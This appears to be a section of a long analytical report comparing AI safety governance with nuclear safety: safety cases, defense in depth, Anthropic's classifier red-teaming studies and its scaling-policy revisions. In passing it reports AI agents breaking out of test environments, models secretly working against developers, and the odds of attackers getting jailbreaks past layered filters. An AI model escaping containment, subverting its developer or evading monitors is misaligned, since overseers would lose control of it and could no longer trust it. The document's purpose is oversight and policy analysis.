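Google decides for itself how much risk from its models is acceptable, whereas in Britain the nuclear regulator, ONR, sets risk thresholds for operators. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, ONR looks for a yearly chance below one in 100,000 for a whole site, and its objective is one in ten million. Operators must also reduce the risk further wherever this is reasonably practicable. The US military's system safety standard specifies how senior an official must be to accept each level of risk, so a program manager cannot accept the most serious risks alone.

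Khlaaf and West are right that a company should not be the only judge of how much danger it may impose on other people. They may overstate how well the older thresholds reflect what society accepts, since regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft from rough assumptions about Concorde. Still, public authorities chose that number and have to answer for it. A strict threshold for AI would also be of limited use until someone can estimate a model's risk with reasonable accuracy because, as the example above shows, a developer could meet almost any target by adjusting a probability that nobody can check.

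### The case against arguing at the end

In March 2026, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who work at the University of York, published the most direct challenge to this borrowing. They support safety cases for AI but think its advocates have taken the name and left behind much of the method. They set out the advocates' reasoning in steps:

1. Safety-critical industries use safety cases.
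2. Those industries have techniques that would also work for frontier AI.
3. AI developers should therefore use safety cases.

If none of the relevant techniques carry over, the second step no longer supports the third. A developer that keeps only the practice of presenting evidence before release should then say so and stop citing nuclear power as support.

Feakins and colleagues say the largest omission is the part of a safety case that covers work done before the product exists. Safety engineers first identify hazards and then change the design to reduce them. Their argument for an aircraft engine rests on decisions made throughout its development, and firing birds into the engine is only one of many steps. Published AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and justify its release on the grounds that testers could not find a serious problem. A fuller case would also cover earlier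 choices, such as whether to limit what a model learns about weapons during training, or whether to use a more capable architecture if it hides the model's reasoning from its supervisors.

The York researchers also find fault with how some AI safety cases connect their parts. In AISI's cyber template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. The researchers also object to a suggestion that regulators turn common safety arguments into hard standards, since safety cases grew out of a system that set goals and left operators free to decide how to meet them. They worry that AI companies will produce "paper safety", documents that only confirm a decision already made. They praise the rigor of the tests and do not accuse the AI researchers of wanting paper safety.

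Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had a more basic objection. He thought that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod example gives Greenblatt's worry some support, though, because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a reason to stop looking for problems.

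### What the advocates can answer

Buhl and colleagues anticipated part of the York critique. They wrote in 2024 that some developers in other fields prepare a safety case before building the system and update it throughout the system's life. They used release as their main example but said a safety case could also inform a decision to begin training. Their sketch also requires a new case once a model has improved beyond its safety margin. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl's group discussed these points, but only briefly.

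The claim that the justification breaks down is less convincing, because Buhl and colleagues did not appeal only to the record of other industries. They also argued that a written argument makes a developer's assumptions easier to find and challenge, and that a flexible method can keep up with a technology that changes quickly. Neither reason depends on the nuclear industry's experience. An advocate who relies on these reasons alone, however, can't use the reputation of nuclear safety cases to support AI ones. That reputation also has limits. Buhl and colleagues admit, citing work by Habli himself, that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners consider the method effective.

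In AISI's defense, it presented its documents as sketches and templates, which help researchers see what evidence is missing. In a later paper, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the institute also cover risk assessment and steps during development, and ask how far current training methods encourage models to deceive. Feakins and colleagues welcome the question but think the paper doesn't address it in enough depth. They also dislike the idea of a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another.

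AI researchers also have a practical reason to focus on finished models, because they lack the theory that lets other engineers predict how a design will perform. This excuses some of the reliance on tests, but not a developer's leaving its training decisions out of the safety case altogether, since those decisions may be the only ones that could remove a hazard rather than guard against it.

### OpenAI applies the method to training

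In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which its AI agents had broken out of their test environments, OpenAI proposed making the safety argument earlier, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally, the company wrote, this documentation would amount to a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

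Under the guidelines, the developer should provide evidence about how it trains, contains and monitors the model. Staff should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating and track how often a model recognises that it is being tested. If it does so too often, the run should not go ahead. The developer should also attack its own test environments to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

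This addresses one part of the York critique, since OpenAI would have to make its argument while it could still change the model. But the guidelines begin after the developer has chosen the architecture and completed the first stage of training. They also divide the model's lifecycle into separate stages, which Feakins and colleagues had warned against.

Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could stop the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the quality of the safety case in their performance reviews. These rules are sensible because a single unconvinced person can prevent a mistake and a manager's pay may depend on taking the work seriously. But everyone with a veto would work for OpenAI, and most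 would have an interest in seeing the run succeed. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too. He thought the guidelines would be a great improvement on current practice, but that following all of them would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

Around the time it published the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals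 had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is more accurate. The dispute matters for safety cases because internal review depends on employees being willing to tell their managers that an argument is weak.

By November 18, OpenAI had moved beyond aspiring to use safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the processes the company has introduced, and says that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

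Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards, work it described as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, agreed to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
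- Demanding tests do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first of these covers how OpenAI made the model, which is where the York researchers wanted AI safety cases to begin. Apollo can publish an unfavorable conclusion but cannot stop a training run. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from what it publishes.

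OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something closer to licensing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, describes a plan by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman for common industry standards. Developers would have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the figures it has published for its own models. The proposal also does not specify how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play.

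## Defense in depth, from nuclear reactors to layered AI safeguards

A reactor's safety case has to explain what happens when part of the plant fails. Nuclear engineers usually answer with defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection. The idea entered their field in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). The value of layered protection, in a reactor or around an AI model, depends on how easily one weakness can defeat several layers at once.

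### Five levels of protection in a reactor

The classic account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), which a group of experts wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that advises governments on nuclear safety. In a typical water-cooled reactor, four barriers hold in the radioactive material: the solid fuel, the metal tubes around it, the closed cooling circuit, and the containment structure. Five levels of defense protect these barriers, and the last level also protects the public if the barriers fail. The example in the table follows a cooling pipe through all five levels.

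| Level | Aim | Main means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design; high-quality construction and operation | Strong materials and wide safety margins keep the pipe from cracking |
| 2 | Detect faults and return to normal operation | Control systems, monitoring and inspection | Inspectors find a crack before the pipe breaks |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Built-in safety systems and accident procedures | The pipe breaks, and emergency cooling protects the fuel |
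| 4 | Control severe accidents | Extra equipment and improvised measures | Emergency cooling fails, and staff pump in water from any source they can find |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant | Authorities shelter or evacuate the people nearby |

*Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017) traces the five levels to a 1988 IAEA report, and the agency's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses them. The first level has priority because a plant generally becomes less predictable once it leaves normal operation. But most severe accidents develop slowly enough for staff to work out what is wrong and restore a failed system.

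Under INSAG-10, an operator may not justify keeping a reactor running with one element of its defenses missing by pointing to those that remain, and may not use accident plans to excuse poor design. The IAEA can only advise, so enforcement falls to national regulators such as Britain's ONR.

INSAG-10 calls the independence of the levels "a key element". A fire, flood or earthquake can threaten it by both starting an accident and disabling the equipment meant to handle it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They protect against shared physical hazards by separating equipment, for example in different fire zones. They protect against shared mistakes in design or maintenance through diversity, which means using different kinds of equipment for the same job. Independent levels are sometimes impossible. Nothing could reliably contain the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel,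 so designers rely on careful choice of materials, extra margins and regular inspection to prevent it.

### The flood at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station were running, and all three shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the station off from the power grid, so diesel generators started to run the cooling systems. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat.

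About 50 minutes later, a tsunami reached the station and rose to roughly 15 metres above sea level. The operator had prepared for about six. The water flooded most of the generators and electrical panels, many of which were in basements. At two of the three reactors it also knocked out the batteries that powered the instruments, so staff had to manage a severe accident without knowing the state of the plant. The fuel in all three reactors melted over the following days, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

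The station had about a dozen backup generators, which is ample if they fail one at a time. Only one continued to supply power after the flood. It stood on higher ground and was cooled by air, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami had wrecked, and it kept two of the other reactors safe. Two more air-cooled generators, which had looked like separate layers of protection, were undamaged but could not supply power because the water had destroyed the panels that connected them to the reactors.

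INSAG-10 had named flooding as a common-cause hazard 15 years earlier. Veneau and colleagues, who worked for the French reactor operator EDF, concluded that the accident raised many questions about nuclear safety but confirmed the merits of defense in depth. EDF has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the surviving generator supports it, because separation and diversity worked in the one place where the station had both.

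### Reason's Swiss cheese

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains, each slice is a barrier, and its holes are weaknesses that open and close at random. Harm occurs when the holes line up. Some holes come from mistakes by people at the front line, and others from old decisions by managers or designers, such as putting generators in the basement at Fukushima.

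The model became popular in medicine because it directs attention away from the nurse or doctor who made the last mistake and toward the system around them. It also makes several weak barriers look reassuring, since random holes rarely line up. The tsunami at Fukushima, however, opened holes in several barriers at once. Anyone who uses the model to argue that a system is safe has to show that no single event could do the same to it.

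### How much three layers are worth

An invented example shows what is at stake. A chatbot has three filters, and each one misses 1 in 10 dangerous requests. If the filters fail independently, the chance that a request gets past all three is:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Now suppose that 5% of each filter's misses are shared, so that the same requests get past all three. Out of 100,000 dangerous requests, each filter misses 10,000, and 500 of these are the same for every filter. Each filter's other 9,500 misses are independent, so about 86 more requests get past all three by coincidence:

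500 + 100,000 × 0.095³ ≈ 586, or about 1 request in 170

The system fails nearly six times as often as it seemed to, although 95% of each filter's failures are still independent. Adding a fourth filter with the same flaw would lower the failure rate only to about 1 in 197, and no number of such filters could lower it below 1 in 200. Cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1% would lower the rate for three filters to about 1 in 500. A developer with money for one improvement should therefore make its filters more different from one another before buying another of the same kind.

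Independence also makes a safety claim easier to check, as it does for an aircraft's backup systems, because each level then needs only moderate reliability, which operators can measure. INSAG-10 lists common-cause effects among the things that are difficult to quantify. In the example, testing each filter would give the 1 in 10, but the 5% would be much harder to find.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If each try has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds is:

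1 − (999/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%

At 1 in 170, it is more than 99%. These figures assume that each try is independent. Someone who keeps sending the same blocked request will do worse than they suggest, and someone who learns from each refusal will do better.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI took over

Anthropic published its plan for "defense-in-depth" in October 2024, alongside version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The plan described safeguards for future models that would need ASL-3 protection, mainly against misuse for weapons. Anthropic called the descriptions "non-binding". The four layers were to work as follows:

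1. Access controls decide which safeguards apply to whom. The public gets the standard ones, while an organisation that needs looser ones, for safety testing for example, first has to satisfy Anthropic that it is trustworthy and has a beneficial purpose.
2. Filters called classifiers read requests and answers during the conversation and can stop an answer before it is complete.
3. Slower monitors examine conversations afterwards. A small, cheap model might scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one.
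4. A rapid-response team deals with new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It retrains the filters, and it can change the model's instructions until a fix is ready.

Anthropic planned to retrain the filters on whatever the monitors and the response team found. This is a strength because the layers support one another, but an attack that nobody notices improves none of them. Anthropic also suggested using its own Claude models as monitors, so a monitor might be closely related to the model it supervised and have similar weaknesses. The plan explained how Anthropic would repair a broken safeguard but not when the company would suspend the service, so it had no equivalent of the rule against running a reactor with a layer missing.

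OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defense in depth as one of five core principles. The post is undated, but Nolan (2025) described it as recent in a March 7, 2025 article, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI wrote that it draws on the layered approaches of "aerospace, nuclear power, and autonomous vehicles", and that all of its defenses "would need to fail" for a safety incident to occur. Its layers include several kinds of safety training, monitoring after release, intelligence from public sources, and information security. OpenAI tests them separately and together.

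The claim that every layer would need to fail for an incident to occur is too strong, because it would be true only if each layer protected against every kind of harm. Information security does nothing about a paying customer who asks for help with a weapon, and a misuse filter on OpenAI's servers can't stop a thief from running a stolen copy of the model elsewhere. Since several of the listed defenses protect against different dangers, one or two failures may be enough for a particular incident. OpenAI's more modest claim later in the same passage, that stacking layers reduces the odds of a failure or attack getting through them all, is reasonable.

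OpenAI's post also differs from the nuclear approach on prevention. At the first level of a reactor's defenses, designers use proven technology and cautious assumptions. OpenAI emphasized "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, learning from its use and improving the safeguards. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that this could expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone had fully dealt with them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but thought that, under one part of it, the company would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding back. A nuclear operator, by contrast, has to show that its plant is safe.

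### Anthropic's tests of its filters

The best public evidence on layered safeguards concerns the second of Anthropic's four layers. In two studies, the company's researchers tested "constitutional classifiers", which are filters trained on artificial examples. A language model generates these examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list includes permitted content because a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry may block ordinary chemistry too.

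In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one filter on users' prompts and another on the model's answers. They then used HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for finding security flaws, to recruit people to attack the system. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

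The main target was a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on the vast majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions. Some participants did obtain harmful information, but many of the highest scores resulted more from weaknesses in the grading than in the filters.

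One report appeared to show a complete success, but the researchers found that the filter had flagged the answers correctly and a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user. A test of the filter alone would have missed this fault. The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

The researchers measured the contribution of each layer by replaying a random sample of the attackers' requests:

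| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Trained refusals | About 14% |
| Trained refusals and the filter on requests | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both filters | 0.5% |

Together, the two filters cut the attackers' success rate to about one twenty-eighth of the rate with trained refusals alone. Trained refusals stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on an unprotected model, while the second filter stopped three-quarters of those that got past the first. Most attacks failed even on the unprotected model, probably because the attackers had altered their questions so much to get around the filters that the answers were no longer useful. The figures may therefore not apply to other attackers.

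Sharma and colleagues also built a version that used less computing power, to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests with unfamiliar attacks, the model blocked 95% of attempts with the filters and 14% without them. The filters raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. An attacker who tries many times still has good odds of getting past a system that blocks 95% of attempts. The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthropic suggested using the filters alongside other safety measures.

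### Cheaper filters and different mistakes

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Participants again looked for universal jailbreaks, this time tested on eight questions. A weakness was "high-risk" if an attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

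| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| A probe that passes suspicious conversations to a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

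The second design used one filter instead of two, yet attackers found weaknesses in it at about half the rate. Each of the older filters checked only one side of the conversation, and some harmful exchanges look harmless from either side alone. Adding layers therefore does not always make a system safer, because a single filter that checks the whole conversation can be better than two that each check part of it.

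The probe in the last design is a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. It adds very little computation because the model has already done most of the work. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted jailbreaks and found that the probe and a separate filter agreed less closely than two filters did. Averaging the probe's score with a small filter's stopped more attacks than combining two filters, even though the second filter needed far more computation than the probe.

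This applies the nuclear engineers' principle of diversity to software. The two filters were both language models with similar training, so they tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe used different evidence. But the probe is not fully independent, because its training examples came from the same source as the filters' and another Claude-based classifier labeled them. If that classifier had a blind spot, the probe could have inherited it. Cunningham and colleagues measured correlation between scores and did not claim to know what share of failures the layers have in common.

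The last two designs also save money by giving up some redundancy. In the final version, the probe checked every conversation but passed only about 5.5% of them to the filter. An attack the probe missed never reached the filter. Developers can set the probe to flag conversations more readily, since a false alarm only sends the conversation to the filter for a second check. Still, the two stages do not amount to two layers of defense, because an attacker who gets past the probe has defeated both, leaving only the model's training and any later monitoring.

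The final system would have refused only 0.05% of requests in ordinary traffic from December 2025. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break it and found one high-risk weakness. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but if weaknesses turn up at random, a system no better than the oldest would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, which makes the designs harder to compare. The final system is probably more secure than the oldest design, but the study gives little reason to rank it above the second and third.

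No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts working outside the reward program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Thousands of hours of failed attempts show how the system holds up against the people who tried, but a more skilled group may do better.

### Attackers who learn

Reason's Swiss cheese model is a poor fit for attackers because, unlike physical faults, they study a safeguard and try again. Sharma and colleagues cite the model in support of their layers, but also note that attackers tend to target a system's weakest component. The two ideas are hard to combine, because the holes in Reason's model line up by chance, while an attacker searches for a way through them. *In Defence of the Human Factor* warns that the holes can line up frequently in computer security, where flaws are common.

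Attackers can also reuse a successful attack. If someone finds a universal jailbreak after 30 hours and posts it online, the next person may need only minutes. The average success rate, which includes the failed attempts, is then a poor measure of the danger. By contrast, an equipment failure at one reactor does not make the same failure more likely at others, unless they share a defect.

A universal jailbreak is a kind of common-cause failure, since one weakness defeats the safeguards on every question. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a good answer about each. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, but if a single trick works either on every question or on none, the chance is 60%. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model to argue that their filters could greatly reduce the help a novice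 receives, and they acknowledged that it assumed independent steps. Because a universal jailbreak would break that assumption, their decision to concentrate on such jailbreaks makes sense.

The model behind the safeguards may also try to get around them. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents found their own ways out of test environments. In that case, monitors built from a similar model would be a poor choice if both had the same training flaw.

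### Raising the cost and buying time

Defenders of layered safeguards can reply that no security system has to be perfect. For this argument, nuclear security, the protection of reactors and materials from thieves and saboteurs, is a closer precedent than nuclear safety. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* explains that fences and other physical barriers detect or delay an intruder and are useful only when combined with a response, so they are not independent layers in the reactor designer's sense. A fence that an intruder can cut through in ten minutes is still good enough if guards arrive in five.

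Anthropic's four layers fit this description well. The filters slow an attacker down, the monitors notice the attempt, and the response team closes the gap. Another invented calculation shows how much detection can add. Suppose again that each try has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, but that each failure also has a 1-in-100 chance of getting the attacker banned. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is:

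0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

Without the risk of a ban, an attacker would have a 63% chance of success in 1,000 tries. Bans lower that chance, but opening ten accounts, one after another, brings it back to 61%. How well monitoring works therefore depends on the access controls, which determine how easily a banned person can return.

The classifier studies provide some evidence that attacks have become harder to find. Participants reported that the four attacks that got the oldest design to answer every question took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the second design took 100 hours. In the first study, the researchers also gave participants advantages that a criminal would lack, by explaining how the system worked and telling them which answers had passed. Attacks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude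 Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards. Its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A novice may not be able to tell which answers are wrong.

These obstacles will deter a casual troublemaker more than a well-funded group. The one high-risk weakness in the final design took 30 hours to find, less than a normal working week. The delay helps if Anthropic detects the attempt and acts before the attacker has enough information to use. It helps much less after that, because repairing the filters does not remove information the attacker already has.

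Theft of the weights leaves even less room for a response, because all the layers that depend on the company's own servers fail at once. Those layers cannot make up for weak protection of the weights. A developer that counts them when estimating the danger from a stolen model repeats the mistake of treating the generators at Fukushima as independent backups.

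## 2024 to 2026: how Anthropic revised its fixed levels and then replaced them

When Anthropic set out its four layers of safeguards in October 2024, it also changed what it meant by a safety level. Over the next sixteen months, it dropped its promise to define each level in advance and then stopped defining new levels. In 2023, its promise to pause development had one narrow exception, for an extreme emergency, but since February 2026 that promise has depended mainly on what competitors do.

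### Version 2.0 replaces tests with arguments

In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on October 15, 2024, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and used it only for precautions. It introduced "Capability Thresholds" for the abilities that made those precautions necessary. Separating the two brought the scheme closer to biosafety, which has separate scales for microbes and laboratories. It also let Anthropic strengthen the safeguards around one dangerous ability without putting the whole model in a higher class.

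Anthropic also removed much of the detail in its testing rules at the same time, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 1.0 had named tests in advance, subject to board approval. Version 2.0 instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for advance approval, and that a fixed test could miss a new danger or raise a false alarm. It also dropped the rule that tests should trigger at one-sixth of the level of real concern, because nobody could predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic admitted that in one field it had not designed its tests to establish that margin even while the rule was in force.

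Anthropic similarly revised its requirements for ASL-3 safeguards, specifying what they had to achieve and leaving staff to choose the methods. A model open to the public still had to withstand intensive attempts at misuse, but access controls and monitoring were enough for use by the company's own staff and trusted customers.

These changes were reasonable for a young field, and regulators who rely on safety cases give operators similar freedom. But Paul Christiano had praised version 1.0 for naming concrete test results that would trigger ASL-3. An outsider can check a test result more easily than an argument, especially when the company both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

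Anthropic also weakened one threshold. Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of the tasks on copying itself and surviving without human help needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, the same result led only to more tests and faster preparation of those safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that these abilities did not justify ASL-3 at the level it first chose. This mattered in practice because the company had already been unsure whether Claude 3 fell below the old criterion. In version 2.0, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

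A footnote also widened the exception for competitors. As Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

### Two amendments before the first ASL-3 model

In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model. In version 2.1, on March 31, 2025, the company dropped what remained of that promise. It had found that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to automating AI research while adding little to the danger from biological weapons, and a single next level could not describe both. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded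 its safeguards.

The observation about levels is sound, and it undermines the numbered scale. The timing was also convenient for Anthropic, which released its first ASL-3 model less than two months later and would soon have had to keep the old promise.

On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 changed a footnote to narrow the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that the main danger from weapons advice came from large numbers of people getting past the misuse filters, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also reasoned that theft of the weights generally did not affect the risk of a model sabotaging AI research inside the company.

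Anthropic's first reason doesn't account for an employee stealing the weights and posting them online, which would give everyone a model with no filters. The company may still have been right that few employees could do this. But Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before first having to meet it.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had ruled out that any earlier model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established it either. In one trial before the release, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this result too close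 to the threshold to dismiss. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

The deployment safeguards covered only these weapons. They relied mainly on classifiers that screened requests and answers, and on rewards for people who reported ways around them. For security, Anthropic used more than 100 controls. It required two people to approve access to the weights, for example, and limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. Because a large model's weights fill an enormous file, the limit slows theft and gives staff time to notice it.

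Anthropic would have been unwise to wait for proof, since a careful laboratory trial takes months and customers could have been using the model in the meantime. The company later counted the episode as a success, saying that it had built better filters because it had to meet ASL-3 and that the safeguards had proved affordable.

Anthropic could take this precaution because it had already described ASL-3 in detail. It had not described ASL-4 in comparable detail, so it could not apply that level as a precaution.

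### Version 3.0 and the end of future levels

By early 2026, Anthropic was running into this problem with AI research. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below this threshold on February 10, 2026, but did not rely on that uncertain judgment alone. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous Opus model.

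Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold for entry-level research work and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The company also stopped listing the controls that future levels would need, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It still uses "ASL-3" to name safeguards it already has in place. For more capable models, it now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers that argument should cover.

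Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its test results fell in the "zone of ambiguity" and gave it little evidence to persuade governments or competitors. American politics had also turned toward competitiveness and growth. In addition, a single company could not implement the strongest safeguards. RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

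Anthropic instead separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. The table summarises the two lists in version 3.4.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
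| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; suggest early-warning policies to governments | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security at RAND's level 4 |
| Carry out serious sabotage in a high-stakes setting, if it is misaligned | Describe the model's abilities, behavior and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
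| Automate or dramatically speed up research, above all on AI | Ambitious security research; central records of AI development, which AI checks for threats; alignment tests; reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering users backed by leading states, insiders with full access, and the models' own goals |

The gap between the last two columns is widest in the bottom row. Anthropic recommends that developers show that even an employee with full access, up to the chief executive, could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for the same models consists mostly of research and record-keeping. The company expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

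### When Anthropic would still have to pause

Since version 3.0, an appendix has set out two situations in which Anthropic must delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
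- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If two companies are a few months apart and one of them has weak safeguards, neither condition applies, so Anthropic has no obligation to wait, though it may choose to. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

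Anthropic defends this by arguing that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on the assumption that the industry is safer with Anthropic near the front. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that a leading company can pull others toward better practices because employees and customers reward those practices. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that this is a bad trade if even the best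 company's practices are far from adequate. Observation can't settle the disagreement, because nobody can see how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

### Honest correction or broken promise

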